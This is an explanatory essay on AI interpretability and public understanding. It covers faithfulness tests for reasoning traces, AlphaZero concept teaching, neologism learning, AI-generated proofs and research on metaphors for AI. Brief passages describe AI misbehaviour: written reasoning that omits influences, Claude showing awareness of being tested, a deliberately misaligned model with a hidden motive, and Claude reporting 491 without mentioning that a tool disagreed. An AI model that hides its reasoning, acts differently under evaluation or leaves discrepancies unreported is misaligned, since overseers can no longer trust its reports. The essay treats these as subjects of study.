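Young describes work by Lanham and colleagues, who cut short, corrupted and paraphrased the written reasoning of Claude models. The answers depended on this text much more in some tasks than in others, so finding that a model relies on its written reasoning in arithmetic is only weak evidence that it does so when giving legal advice.

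A trace can pass all these tests and still be incomplete. If a model had used both its written steps and a professor's opinion, editing the steps would change the answer without revealing the opinion's influence. Finding such omissions requires tests that alter the question, as the planted hints do. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, propose a broader set of tests for today's reasoning models. Some involve interventions, while others examine the process a model followed or the properties of its output. Researchers can also trace whether the activations behind the answer draw on the tokens of the step that supposedly led to it.

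All of this requires running the model many times with altered text. The developer can do that, and so can anyone who can download the model, but a patient or loan applicant who has received one answer and a summary of the reasoning can't.

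## Whether people can learn concepts that only machines have

People can learn some concepts without having them explained in words. Medical students learn to spot a tumour on a scan largely by looking at many scans with someone who can already do it. People might learn some machine concepts the same way, even when no verbalizer or written reasoning describes them properly.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They then tried to teach these concepts to four of the best players in the world, using examples.

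### Finding a concept in AlphaZero

Before it moves, AlphaZero explores a tree of possible continuations, settles on one line of play and rejects the others. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept usually lies behind this choice, and that it corresponds to a direction in AlphaZero's activations. They take the activations for the positions in the chosen line, $z_1^+, z_2^+, \dots$, and for the positions at the same depth in a worse line, $z_1^-, z_2^-, \dots$. A program then searches for a list of numbers $v$ such that

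$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every depth } t.$$

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding up the results. Suppose each activation had only three numbers, and the chosen line gave (2, 5, 1) and then (1, 6, 3), while the worse line gave (3, 1, 1) and then (2, 2, 4). The list $v = (0, 1, 0)$ meets the condition because it gives the chosen line scores of 5 and 6 and the worse line scores of 1 and 2. Other lists would work too, so the program favors lists with small entries, most of them zero. Comparing the chosen line with several worse ones narrows the options further.

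When AlphaZero chooses a line because it prevents something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality. They ignore pairs of lines that AlphaZero rates about equally, since its choice between them may be arbitrary.

A direction that separates a few lines of play might not represent a more general concept. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, therefore reports tests on concepts that people had already labelled. The condition held for 99% of new examples when the concept was the presence of a particular piece and 92% when it was a strategic theme, but only 76% when it was taken from Stockfish, another chess program. When the researchers pushed AlphaZero's activations along the directions for strategic themes, it solved more puzzles on those themes, so at least some of the directions influence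 its moves.

### Choosing what to teach

To find concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in its training, the researchers took two versions of it, one considerably stronger than the other, and kept the positions where the two chose different moves. This still produced far too many directions, most of them familiar or useless.

To find the useful concepts, they tried teaching each one to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished version on fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it to copy the finished version's choices on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. Students trained this way improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These students also got better at random positions, so the examples may have partly taught them to play better in general.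 This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

To test for novelty, the researchers ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through AlphaZero and found the main directions of variation in each set of activations. They tried to rebuild each concept from each set of directions and kept it only if the directions from AlphaZero's games always gave the smaller error. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teaching test. At these rates, about 24 of 1,000 candidates would pass the teaching test and 17 or 18 would pass both.

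A concept can pass the novelty test even if people know the idea but rarely play it, because the test uses only games. There is some broader evidence that AlphaZero's games contain something extra. In one late layer, the activations for its games varied along 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the grandmasters' games, even though the positions were no more varied. This difference of about 5% is suggestive, but it doesn't show what the extra directions represent.

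### Four grandmasters

The four participants, thanked by name in the 2023 version, were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. They never saw a name or definition for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

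| Grandmaster | Solved before seeing AlphaZero's lines | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, scored the same on 3 and did worse on 2. Schut and colleagues don't say which scores belong to which player.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, where it provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square either way, but AlphaZero's route leaves the black pawn on h6, which weakens the protection around Black's king. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which leaves White better if the pawn is on h6 and lost if it isn't. The player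 who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles beforehand and two of the four afterwards.

Anyone who knows chess can follow that explanation, so the individual plan can be put into words. Most of the ideas in it are familiar too. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations. The new part seems to be how AlphaZero combines such ideas and how much weight it gives to each. For example, it gives less weight than people do to the value of the pieces, and it switches more readily from one side of the board to the other.

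It's harder to say what the puzzles for one concept have in common. Schut and colleagues roughly describe one concept as manoeuvres that span the whole board, but warn that such labels oversimplify. For the concept with the bishop, they admit the exact link between the examples isn't clear. So the grandmaster may have learned something that nobody, including the researchers, can define.

### What four players can establish

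All four players improved, and the researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, so they didn't deliberately save the easier ones for the second test. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of how much such an average varies by chance) of 0.12. That error looks too small, because eight rises and two falls, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, should give at least 0.3 by the usual formula. Even with the larger error, the average gain would be more than twice the error.

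The study had no control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the players to look for complicated and counterintuitive moves in general. They think this is less likely with players who look for such moves all the time. But the players had also just learned what sort of answer counted as correct, which could have helped them even if they hadn't grasped the concept.

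The researchers compared teaching the student network the concept with teaching it random positions, but they had no such control for the grandmasters. A similar comparison would be possible even with four people. Each could study one concept, then try puzzles on that concept and on another they hadn't studied. If they improved equally on both, they would probably have learned a general lesson about AlphaZero's style. The researchers instead gave the players different sets of concepts, to cover as many concepts as possible.

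The scores may also miss some learning. The 2023 version reports that the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but then chose another. It also describes a player who apparently failed to learn a concept that involved valuing space and active pieces over an extra pawn. The player rejected AlphaZero's move because Black could reply with a rook move that kept the extra pawn. In AlphaZero's analysis, that reply left the rook misplaced.

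The study is good evidence that people at the very top of a field can use a few examples to get better at predicting a superhuman program's choices, but it provides little evidence about anyone else. Schut and colleagues chose champions because they thought only such players might be close enough to AlphaZero's knowledge to learn it, and they expect that other people may need different teaching.

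### Move 37 and imitation

Go players have had years to study AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol. They can replay it and may have learned to consider similar moves in similar positions, but Hewitt and colleagues think nobody yet understands the general concept behind it.

After a superhuman program appears, people can change how they play without learning the program's concepts. They can memorize its opening moves, for instance. Schut and colleagues mention early research on whether chess players have adopted AlphaZero's ideas. Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan analysed some of these ideas in their book *Game Changer*. People noticed, for example, that AlphaZero often advanced the pawns at the edges of the board. A player can copy that habit without knowing when AlphaZero would avoid it.

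Better moves late in a game would be stronger evidence than better openings, because most positions are new by then and memory helps less. Even better late moves wouldn't prove that players had learned the concept behind move 37, since practising against a stronger opponent can improve many skills at once.

### Giving a model a new word

The grandmasters learned without words. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues study how to put concepts into words. They teach a language model a new word for a concept, then ask the model what the word means.

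A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called the token's embedding. The researchers add a token for the new word and start it with the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "accurate" or "single". They then train the model on questions like "How do I get promoted?", each followed by a request for the kind of answer the new word describes. Each question comes with the model's usual answer and one that has the desired quality, such as being a single sentence. Training changes only the new word's embedding, to make the desired answer more likely and the usual one less likely.

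The researchers tried this with seven concepts on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. They then asked the model to describe the word for each concept, although it had never seen any of these words described. It described the word for deliberately wrong answers as a lack of complete, coherent or meaningful answers, "like a digital shrug".

The model might have invented that, so the researchers substituted the description for the new word in the original request and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation. The score is

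$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{usual result}}{\text{result in training examples} - \text{usual result}}.$$

A score of 100% means the answers had as much of the quality as the training examples did. Another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, wrote the long descriptions in the table by summarizing Gemma's answers to a set of questions about each word.

| Quality of the answers | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
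|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The long descriptions usually worked well, but a high score doesn't mean a description is right. The description for wrong answers included an instruction to reply with random words or strings of characters. This made the answers even more wrong than the training examples, so the description scored 127%. A person who learned the concept from it would learn something more extreme than the original.

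Some of the synonyms seem to come from the word used as the starting embedding. For the frequent use of "like", the researchers started from "single", and the model's synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". None closed more than 5% of the gap. In this case at least, the synonyms appear to describe the starting word rather than what the embedding had learned.

### Why "lack" meant "brief"

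The most surprising synonym came from an informal experiment. The researchers had trained a word for single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for ten synonyms. One of them was "lack". They tried asking Gemma for "a lack answer", and the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training examples averaged 1.2 sentences, so

$$\frac{15.8 - 42.9}{1.2 - 42.9} \approx 65\%$$

of the gap had closed. The word also worked on Gemini-2.5-Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. Asked for a lack answer about tiramisu, Gemma compressed the recipe into a few words, ending with "Repeat."

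Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms because they have the same effect on a model, though people see no connection between them. In hindsight, a person can guess that a "lack" answer leaves out most of what an answer usually contains. The two models come from the same company and may share training text, so the word might not work as well on models from other companies.

Some of the effect may come from the form of the request. In the main experiment on short answers, asking for "an accurate answer" closed 27% of the gap by itself, even though "accurate" was supposed to be a neutral starting word. But the form can't explain the whole effect, because asking for "a record answer" didn't change the number of sentences. Testing "lack" alongside a few dozen randomly chosen nouns would better show how unusual it is.

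People chose all seven concepts in the table, so these experiments mainly teach human concepts to a machine. One further experiment comes closer to teaching people a machine's concept. Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to Gemma's usual ones. No ordinary word describes this quality, which is defined by a machine's probability estimates. Requests that used the new word succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% for requests that contained five examples instead. The researchers didn't test whether a person could learn to recognize the quality by reading enough of these answers.

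### Proofs that are verified but not explained

Mathematicians can learn from machines in a different way, because AI systems can write out whole arguments in notation that mathematicians already use. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, organized into 372 groups of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that about 300 of the results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for checking proofs.

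A computer can check a formal proof without understanding it. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives the definition that the mathematician David Hilbert introduced about a century ago. A proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements of the form "A" and "if A, then B". Checking the list requires only comparing each line with the axioms and the lines before it.

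Proofs without a Lean version depend on human readers to check them. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports, citing Retraction Watch, that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error the day after publishing them, and revised 14 others.

Reports of what mathematicians understood are mostly anecdotes. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Tom's Hardware says some researchers found nonsensical explanations. Praise for the results is also weak evidence that mathematicians understood them. In Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says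 a human who had proved the release's result related to the Riemann hypothesis would win a Fields Medal, mathematics' most famous prize. The Free Press Journal notes that a person had edited that manuscript to make it readable.

Some earlier results seem to have been easier to learn from. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that mathematicians have already built on its model's disproof, in May 2026, of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about points exactly one unit apart. This is OpenAI's own account, but when people use an idea, that is better evidence that they understand it than when they admire it. Experts told Scientific American that two of the ten results in the later announcement relied on ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. If so, those experts understood the proofs well enough to recognize the ideas, and the ideas weren't unique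 to the machine.

The American mathematician William Thurston, quoted in Bessis's *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), thought that mathematics produces clarity and understanding, and that theorems alone are not enough. On this view, most of the work can remain after a verified proof has established that a theorem is true. András Juhász of the University of Oxford argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians should aim to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whether people or AI systems make the discoveries. He and Thurston could agree that a proof nobody can follow contributes less than one that people can use.

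OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, shows that the proof a computer checks can differ from the one people read. In September 2026, the company published a written solution and a computer-checked proof in Lean. A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the two didn't match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. In that case, a mathematician who mastered the paper would not have learned the argument that the computer checked.

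Later claims are even harder to understand. In October, OpenAI said its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether a theory used in particle physics is mathematically sound. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists examines it. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Pagel (2026) says in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that the announcement was four pages long and came with about 17 million lines of Lean code. Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”* describes the result as a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which is a stronger claim, and puts the proof at roughly 250,000 pages.

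Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organization that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and expressed "full confidence" in the proof. Programmers have written the core of the checker in several languages, so one bug is unlikely to affect every version. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, but that takes far less reading than the proof. There is strong evidence that the result is correct, but little sign so far that anyone has learned why it is true.

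Unlike the four-colour proof, these proofs didn't come with a plan drawn up by a person, so people may have to find one themselves. The reasoning behind the proofs would help, but OpenAI released abridged summaries of it for only 10 of its 372 groups. Even a clear proof might not show how the model found it. Mathematicians often leave out the false starts and guesses that led them to a result, and a model that learned from their papers may do the same.

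### Telling the concept from a substitute

A person might match a machine's choices using a different concept that usually gives the same answers. Someone who learned to distrust the obvious move could do better on the grandmasters' final puzzles without learning any of AlphaZero's concepts, because every puzzle was an example of one of those concepts. A stricter test would add similar-looking positions where AlphaZero plays the obvious move. A player who had learned the concept should do well on both kinds of position, but one who only distrusted obvious moves would fail on the added ones.

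AlphaZero's mistakes could also help test whether a player has learned the concept. If a stronger program found positions where the concept misled AlphaZero, researchers could ask the player what AlphaZero would do there. A player who had learned the concept should be able to name the mistake, while one who had only become better at chess would tend to name the best move.

The most direct test would be to suppress the concept's direction in AlphaZero's activations and record which of its moves changed. Researchers could then show the positions to players who had studied that concept and to players who had studied another, and ask both groups to predict which moves changed. If the first group did clearly better, those players would have learned something about what AlphaZero uses to choose its moves, as well as which moves it chooses. Most of the method exists, because Schut and colleagues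 have already strengthened the directions for familiar concepts and seen AlphaZero's play change.

A similar test could show whether people had learned a new word from a language model. They would read answers the model wrote with and without the word in its prompt, then sort new answers into the same two groups. The new answers should include some that are short, flattering or unusual for other reasons, so that people couldn't rely on one of those qualities. People who succeeded could then teach the word to somebody else with their own examples, and the researchers could check whether it still meant the same thing to the model.

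A reader could try to adapt a proof's main idea to a related theorem and predict where the idea would stop working. Success would be good evidence that the reader understood the proof, but it would take a separate test to show whether the model had used the same idea to discover the proof.

When someone learns a substitute for a machine's concept instead of the concept itself, how much the difference matters depends on why they wanted the concept. A chess player who wins more games with the substitute has little reason to mind. But a doctor who has learned to match a diagnostic system on ordinary patients might misjudge an unusual patient, for whom the system's concept and the doctor's substitute give different answers.

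## What metaphors and simplifications do to the message

News stories about AI usually replace the machine's concepts with a comparison to something familiar. People read that a model thinks, or that it's just autocomplete, and they use what they know about thinking or autocomplete to guess what the model will do.

A metaphor applies some features of a familiar thing to an unfamiliar one and hides others. *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* gives the example of a "refugee flood". People stop floods with dams, so the phrase makes fences seem like the natural response to refugees. It conveys large numbers and movement but hides that refugees, unlike water, have reasons for moving.

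### Common metaphors for AI

*AI is Like…*, a review from the Institute for Law & AI, collects dozens of metaphors for AI, including a brain, an alien, a black box and a trick. Each is accurate in some respects, so asking what people wrongly infer from a metaphor is more useful than asking whether it is true.

"Thinking" rightly suggests that a model does intermediate work that affects its answer, such as representing a rhyme before it writes the line. But people often experience their own thinking as a silent voice that speaks in sentences, so readers may expect activations to contain sentences that a good enough tool could read out. Making Science Public's *Metaphors in AI and genomics going beyond blueprints and parrots* (2026) points out that "learning", "attention" and "memory" are so embedded in the technical vocabulary that hardly anyone sees them as metaphors. In a language model,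 attention moves information between tokens, which has little to do with concentrating.

"Black box" fits the experience of someone who types a question into a chatbot and sees only the reply. Mint uses the phrase for a model's layers, which it says were long "largely impenetrable". Developers can record every number inside a model, but the phrase wrongly implies that the inside is sealed off. People who picture a sealed box may conclude that nobody can learn anything about a model, or that one good tool will reveal everything in it at once.

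"Autocomplete" describes a language model's output accurately, since the model produces text one token at a time. It also explains why a model can write a fluent sentence that is false. But people know autocomplete from their phones, where it seems to look only a word or two ahead, so they may infer that a language model can't plan. Claude's rhymes are evidence that it can. Calling a model a next-word predictor doesn't explain how it chooses the word.

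"Alien mind" is a useful warning that a system may fail at things people find easy and succeed at things they find hard. It can also make people expect concepts with no connection to ours, or a being with plans of its own. But language models learn from human writing and group many everyday objects roughly as people do. The metaphor suits AlphaZero's chess better, though researchers found many familiar ideas there too.

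Calling a model a role-player helps readers interpret sentences like "I'm afraid of being switched off". Such a sentence may belong to a character the model is writing, just as an actor's lines belong to a part. But an actor still has their own beliefs and intentions after the play, and the comparison doesn't show that a model has anything similar. It may also suggest that a model's actions have no real effects, when a model playing a thief can steal real money if it has access to a bank account.

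The American computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discussed metaphors for AI in "The metaphors of artificial intelligence", a 2024 essay in *Science*. In a 2026 interview about the essay on the podcast Many Minds, she also talks about models as parrots, crowds and blurry copies of the web. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports her concern that human-like terms affect how general people think a system's abilities are, and that they can mislead scientists as well as the public. For example, a test called "reading comprehension" sounds as if it measures everything a person does when they read and understand a letter. Mitchell recommends more precise and less inflated language.

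Other researchers prefer to compare large models to libraries or markets. The same overview describes their proposal to treat the models as cultural and social technologies that make information from many people available and reorganize it. The comparison draws attention to the people who wrote the training text. It is less helpful for explaining a system that plans a task and carries it out, because libraries don't do that.

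People can also apply the comparison in reverse. *LLMorphism* (2026) describes a belief that human thought works like a language model, and predicts that this belief will spread because people and models produce similar text. An education commentary from NEPC, which discusses Mitchell's essay, warns that people may expect less of human counsellors if they come to see counselling as producing phrases that sound empathetic.

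### The public's own metaphors

In *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…". They collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024 and sorted most of them into 20 groups. The largest were tools and brains, with about 10% each, followed by search engines with 9%. Teachers made up 3%, gods 1% and thieves 0.5%. *The Mirror and the Black Box* (2026) describes a similar range of metaphors, from Swiss Army knives to "digital gods".

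Cheng and colleagues measured how human-like each metaphor was by having a language model estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". "He is a teacher" is more likely than "It is a teacher", so "teacher" counts as human-like. The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% over the period. "Friend", "teacher" and "assistant" became more common, while "computer" and "search engine" became less common.

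They also report a 41% rise in warmth, meaning how friendly and well-intentioned AI seems in the metaphors. That result deserves more caution, because a program scored warmth by how close each metaphor was to lists of warm and cold words, and it gave positive scores to "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief". Such errors may cancel out across thousands of answers, but they make the exact figure hard to trust.

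The metaphors were related to people's attitudes. Demographic details, the date and use of AI tools accounted for 12% of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21%. This doesn't show that metaphors change trust, because people who already trust AI may be more likely to call it a friend. To test whether they do, researchers have to choose the metaphor.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

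The psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky ran the best-known experiments of this kind. For *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), they first asked 28 people how to deal with a literal beast or virus in a city. Everyone wanted to capture the beast, then kill or cage it. For the virus, everyone wanted to find the source and stop the spread.

Other participants read a short report about crime in a fictional city called Addison. Some read that crime was a beast preying on the city, and others that it was a virus infecting the city. Both groups mostly favoured law enforcement, but those who read about a beast favoured it more. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013) found that the metaphor had an effect even when people could compare a list of solutions. Very few participants thought it had played an important part in their choice.

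A follow-up by Gerard Steen and colleagues, *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014), found no difference between the effects of the beast and virus metaphors. The crime report in the original studies contained other metaphors, such as the city's weakened "defense systems", and had no version without a metaphor. Steen and colleagues added one, and in some experiments they also asked people for their preferences before they read the report. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they read.

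Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that public opinion on crime had shifted since their first studies, and reported that the metaphors still had an influence. A German team also reproduced the main effect in 2016. FORRT's record for the 2011 paper, *Metaphors We Think With*, lists no other replication, so it provides little evidence about the dispute with Steen and colleagues. A single metaphor can probably shift opinion a little under some conditions, but the effect is too fragile to assume that every vivid phrase in a newspaper changes readers' minds.

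### Giving people a metaphor for AI

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the metaphor and kept the system the same. Participants planned a holiday with what they believed was a chatbot. It was really one of five trained people, who didn't know which description the participant had seen. Some participants read that the bot was modelled after a toddler or an inexperienced teenager. Others read that it was like a trained professional or a shrewd travel executive. These are the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5:

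| Rating | Described as less competent | Described as more competent |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use expected beforehand | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Ease of use afterwards | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to keep using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |

People liked the same service more when it beat their expectations. In a later study, however, potential users were more attracted to bots that sounded competent, so a company has a reason to oversell its product before anyone tries it. Khadpe and colleagues suggest that a modest metaphor helps regardless of how competent the system is. But every participant dealt with a capable human, so their evidence doesn't cover weak systems, and a bot described as a toddler might do badly if it also performed like one.

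Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, showed three groups of people a video of under five minutes. Each group's video presented language models as either machines, tools or companions. A fourth group saw no video. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far models had each of 40 mental capacities, from doing computations to feeling tired. The average rating was 2.76 after the companion video and 2.40 for everyone else. The difference came from ratings of thinking and emotions. Almost nobody in any group thought that models could get tired or hungry.

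Seeing models as more human-like didn't make people trust them more. Trust in their output was lower after the companion video (4.31) than after the tool video (4.77).

In a second study with 604 people, Chen and colleagues tested whether the videos changed people's behavior. Participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional system called Theta, and gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time whichever video they had seen. The machine video made a difference only when Theta contradicted itself. People who had watched it agreed with those responses 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all groups. The videos therefore changed beliefs about the system more than reliance on it, at least for trivia with nothing at stake.

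These videos differed in content as well as wording, since the companion video described models as having intentions. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, varied only the wording. They gave people seven or eight pages of articles about language models or recommendation systems. Where one version said that nobody understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

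They compared how much each version changed people's views on matters such as responsibility for harm, loss of control and jobs. To weigh the evidence, they used a Bayes factor:

$$\text{BF} = \frac{\text{probability of the data if there is an effect}}{\text{probability of the data if there is none}}$$

A value of 10 means that the data are ten times as likely if the effect exists as if it does not, and a value of 1/10 means that they are ten times as likely if it does not exist. For 12 of the 13 outcomes, the evidence favoured no effect of human-like wording. The result for the other outcome, whether AI could match human teachers, was inconclusive.

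Another group read articles about the dangers of AI, and their view of its effect on society became more negative (Bayes factor of about 147,000). They also lost confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor of about 37), but that result is less certain because they were asked different questions about testing before and after reading. People's opinions can evidently change in one sitting, and the content of an article seems to matter more than whether its author uses the word "thinks".

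Hou and colleagues point out that they measured only immediate effects, and that years of reading about machines that think might have a larger effect. They also didn't ask what mental capacities people attribute to AI, the measure on which Chen and colleagues found their clearest effect. Someone could form a false idea of how a model works without changing their mind about jobs.

### When a false statement helps

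Scientists use false statements on purpose. The ideal gas law,

$$PV = nRT,$$

relates the pressure $P$, volume $V$ and temperature $T$ of an amount $n$ of gas, with $R$ a constant. It treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. No real gas is like that, but the law works well for the air in a room. It works badly for a gas so compressed that it is about to turn into liquid.

The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such statements felicitous falsehoods in *True Enough* (2017). They help people understand something by making a feature of it easier to see, and their inaccuracy doesn't matter for the purpose at hand. Angela Potochnik stresses in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017) that purposes differ. Scientists idealize to bring out the causal pattern they care about, so two scientists may need incompatible simplifications of the same thing.

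Will Fleisher applied this idea to AI in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). Some tools explain a complicated system by fitting a simple model to its behaviour near one case. Critics object that the simple model isn't what the system computed. Fleisher replies that the simple model can still help people understand the system, as idealized models do in science.

Suppose a system scores loan applicants by squaring a number $x$. An applicant at $x = 3$ can safely use the straight line $6x - 9$ to estimate the effect of a small change, since at $x = 3.1$ the system gives 9.61 and the line gives 9.6. But an applicant at $x = 10$ would get a badly wrong answer, because the system gives 100 there and the line gives 51. The formula for the line doesn't show where it is accurate.

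A false statement can aid understanding if its users know where it fails. Physics students learn the limits of the gas law along with the law, but newspaper readers often get a metaphor without its limits. "It predicts the next word" is a good simplification for explaining why a chatbot invents a reference, but a writer who uses it should add that it doesn't settle whether the model plans. Windows on Theory's *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023) makes a similar distinction. Its author uses metaphors when teaching, but distrusts articles that claim AI will certainly cause something because it is "just like" something else.

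### Easy texts and confident readers

Simplifying a text can also make readers more confident in their own judgment. Lisa Scharrer and colleagues gave laypeople articles on scientific topics, some written for the public and some for experts. After reading the easier articles, people agreed more with the claims and were more confident that they could judge them without an expert's help. The researchers call this the easiness effect. An easy article can leave out complications that would show readers how much they don't know.

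Simplified writing can make readers more confident, and some of that extra confidence may be justified, since they did understand more of what they read. Difficult writing isn't better, because someone who gives up on the second paragraph learns nothing. The danger of simplifying is that readers can't tell whether the subject is simple or the writer made it seem simple.

Exaggeration often starts before a journalist is involved. In 2014, Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared papers on health research with British universities' press releases about them and the news stories that followed. They looked for advice, causal claims and conclusions about humans that went beyond the paper. Most of the stories were exaggerated when the press release was, but few were when it wasn't. The study couldn't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, but that is the most likely explanation,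 because journalists often work from the release. Exaggerated releases didn't clearly get more coverage, so universities seem to have gained little from them.

Language models now write many summaries and can add their own errors. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) compared summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts and found that many of the summaries made broader claims. A typical change is from "the drug reduced pain in these patients" to "the drug reduces pain", which turns a result about one group into a claim about everybody. The models overgeneralized more when asked to avoid inaccuracies. These models are now old, but the mistake is easy to miss in any summary because the broader sentence is shorter and reads better.

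### From "activations" to "thoughts"

Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in English, is an example of how a claim can become stronger as it reaches the public. The paper's title refers to "unsupervised explanations of LLM activations". The announcement's title is about turning "Claude's thoughts into text", and its first paragraph says that activations encode those thoughts. A later blog post has the headline *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*.

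The claim that Claude knows when researchers are testing it changed in a similar way. Anthropic's announcement reports signs of this awareness on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Near the top, it says only that the tool "suggested" the models believed they were being tested. Further down, a caption says a description "reveals" Claude's suspicions. The blog post says "Claude is thinking it is being tested", without mentioning in that sentence that another model wrote the description or that one suggestive description out of 50 was enough to flag a transcript.

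The announcement has a section on limits, which warns that descriptions can be wrong and gives the example of one that invented the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". It also repeats the paper's advice to read for themes and recommends checking findings by other methods. But it leaves out the verbalizer's early training on another model's guesses. The omission matters for a headline about thoughts, because that training helps explain why the descriptions sound like someone thinking.

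One result also needs more context than it got. An automated investigator using the tool found the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model 12 to 15% of the time, against less than 3% with other tools. The announcement says the investigator had no access to the training data, but according to the blog post, the paper adds that with such access, a plain keyword search beat every other tool.

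The blog post also describes a case that could easily have produced a worse headline, such as "AI caught lying about its results." Claude worked out that the answer to a sum was 491, a software tool returned 492, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the disagreement. The description referred to deception, but only as Claude gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that Claude had registered the mismatch after the fact and hadn't planned to mislead anyone.

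A more accurate headline would be "Anthropic's new tool writes captions for Claude's activations, and some of them are wrong." It is duller, but readers would learn from it that the words come from the tool and that they shouldn't believe all of them.

### The bots that "invented a language"

In 2017, researchers at Facebook trained two programs to bargain over books, hats and balls. The programs first learned from human negotiations and then practised against each other, with a reward for getting a good deal but none for writing proper English. When both programs kept adjusting to each other, their messages drifted into odd repetitions, such as "to me" several times in a row.

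Facebook's researchers changed the bots' training because they wanted programs that could bargain with people. Some news outlets reported instead that the bots had invented their own language and that Facebook had shut them down in alarm. Engineers routinely stop and adjust experiments like this, but "shut down" makes it sound like an emergency.

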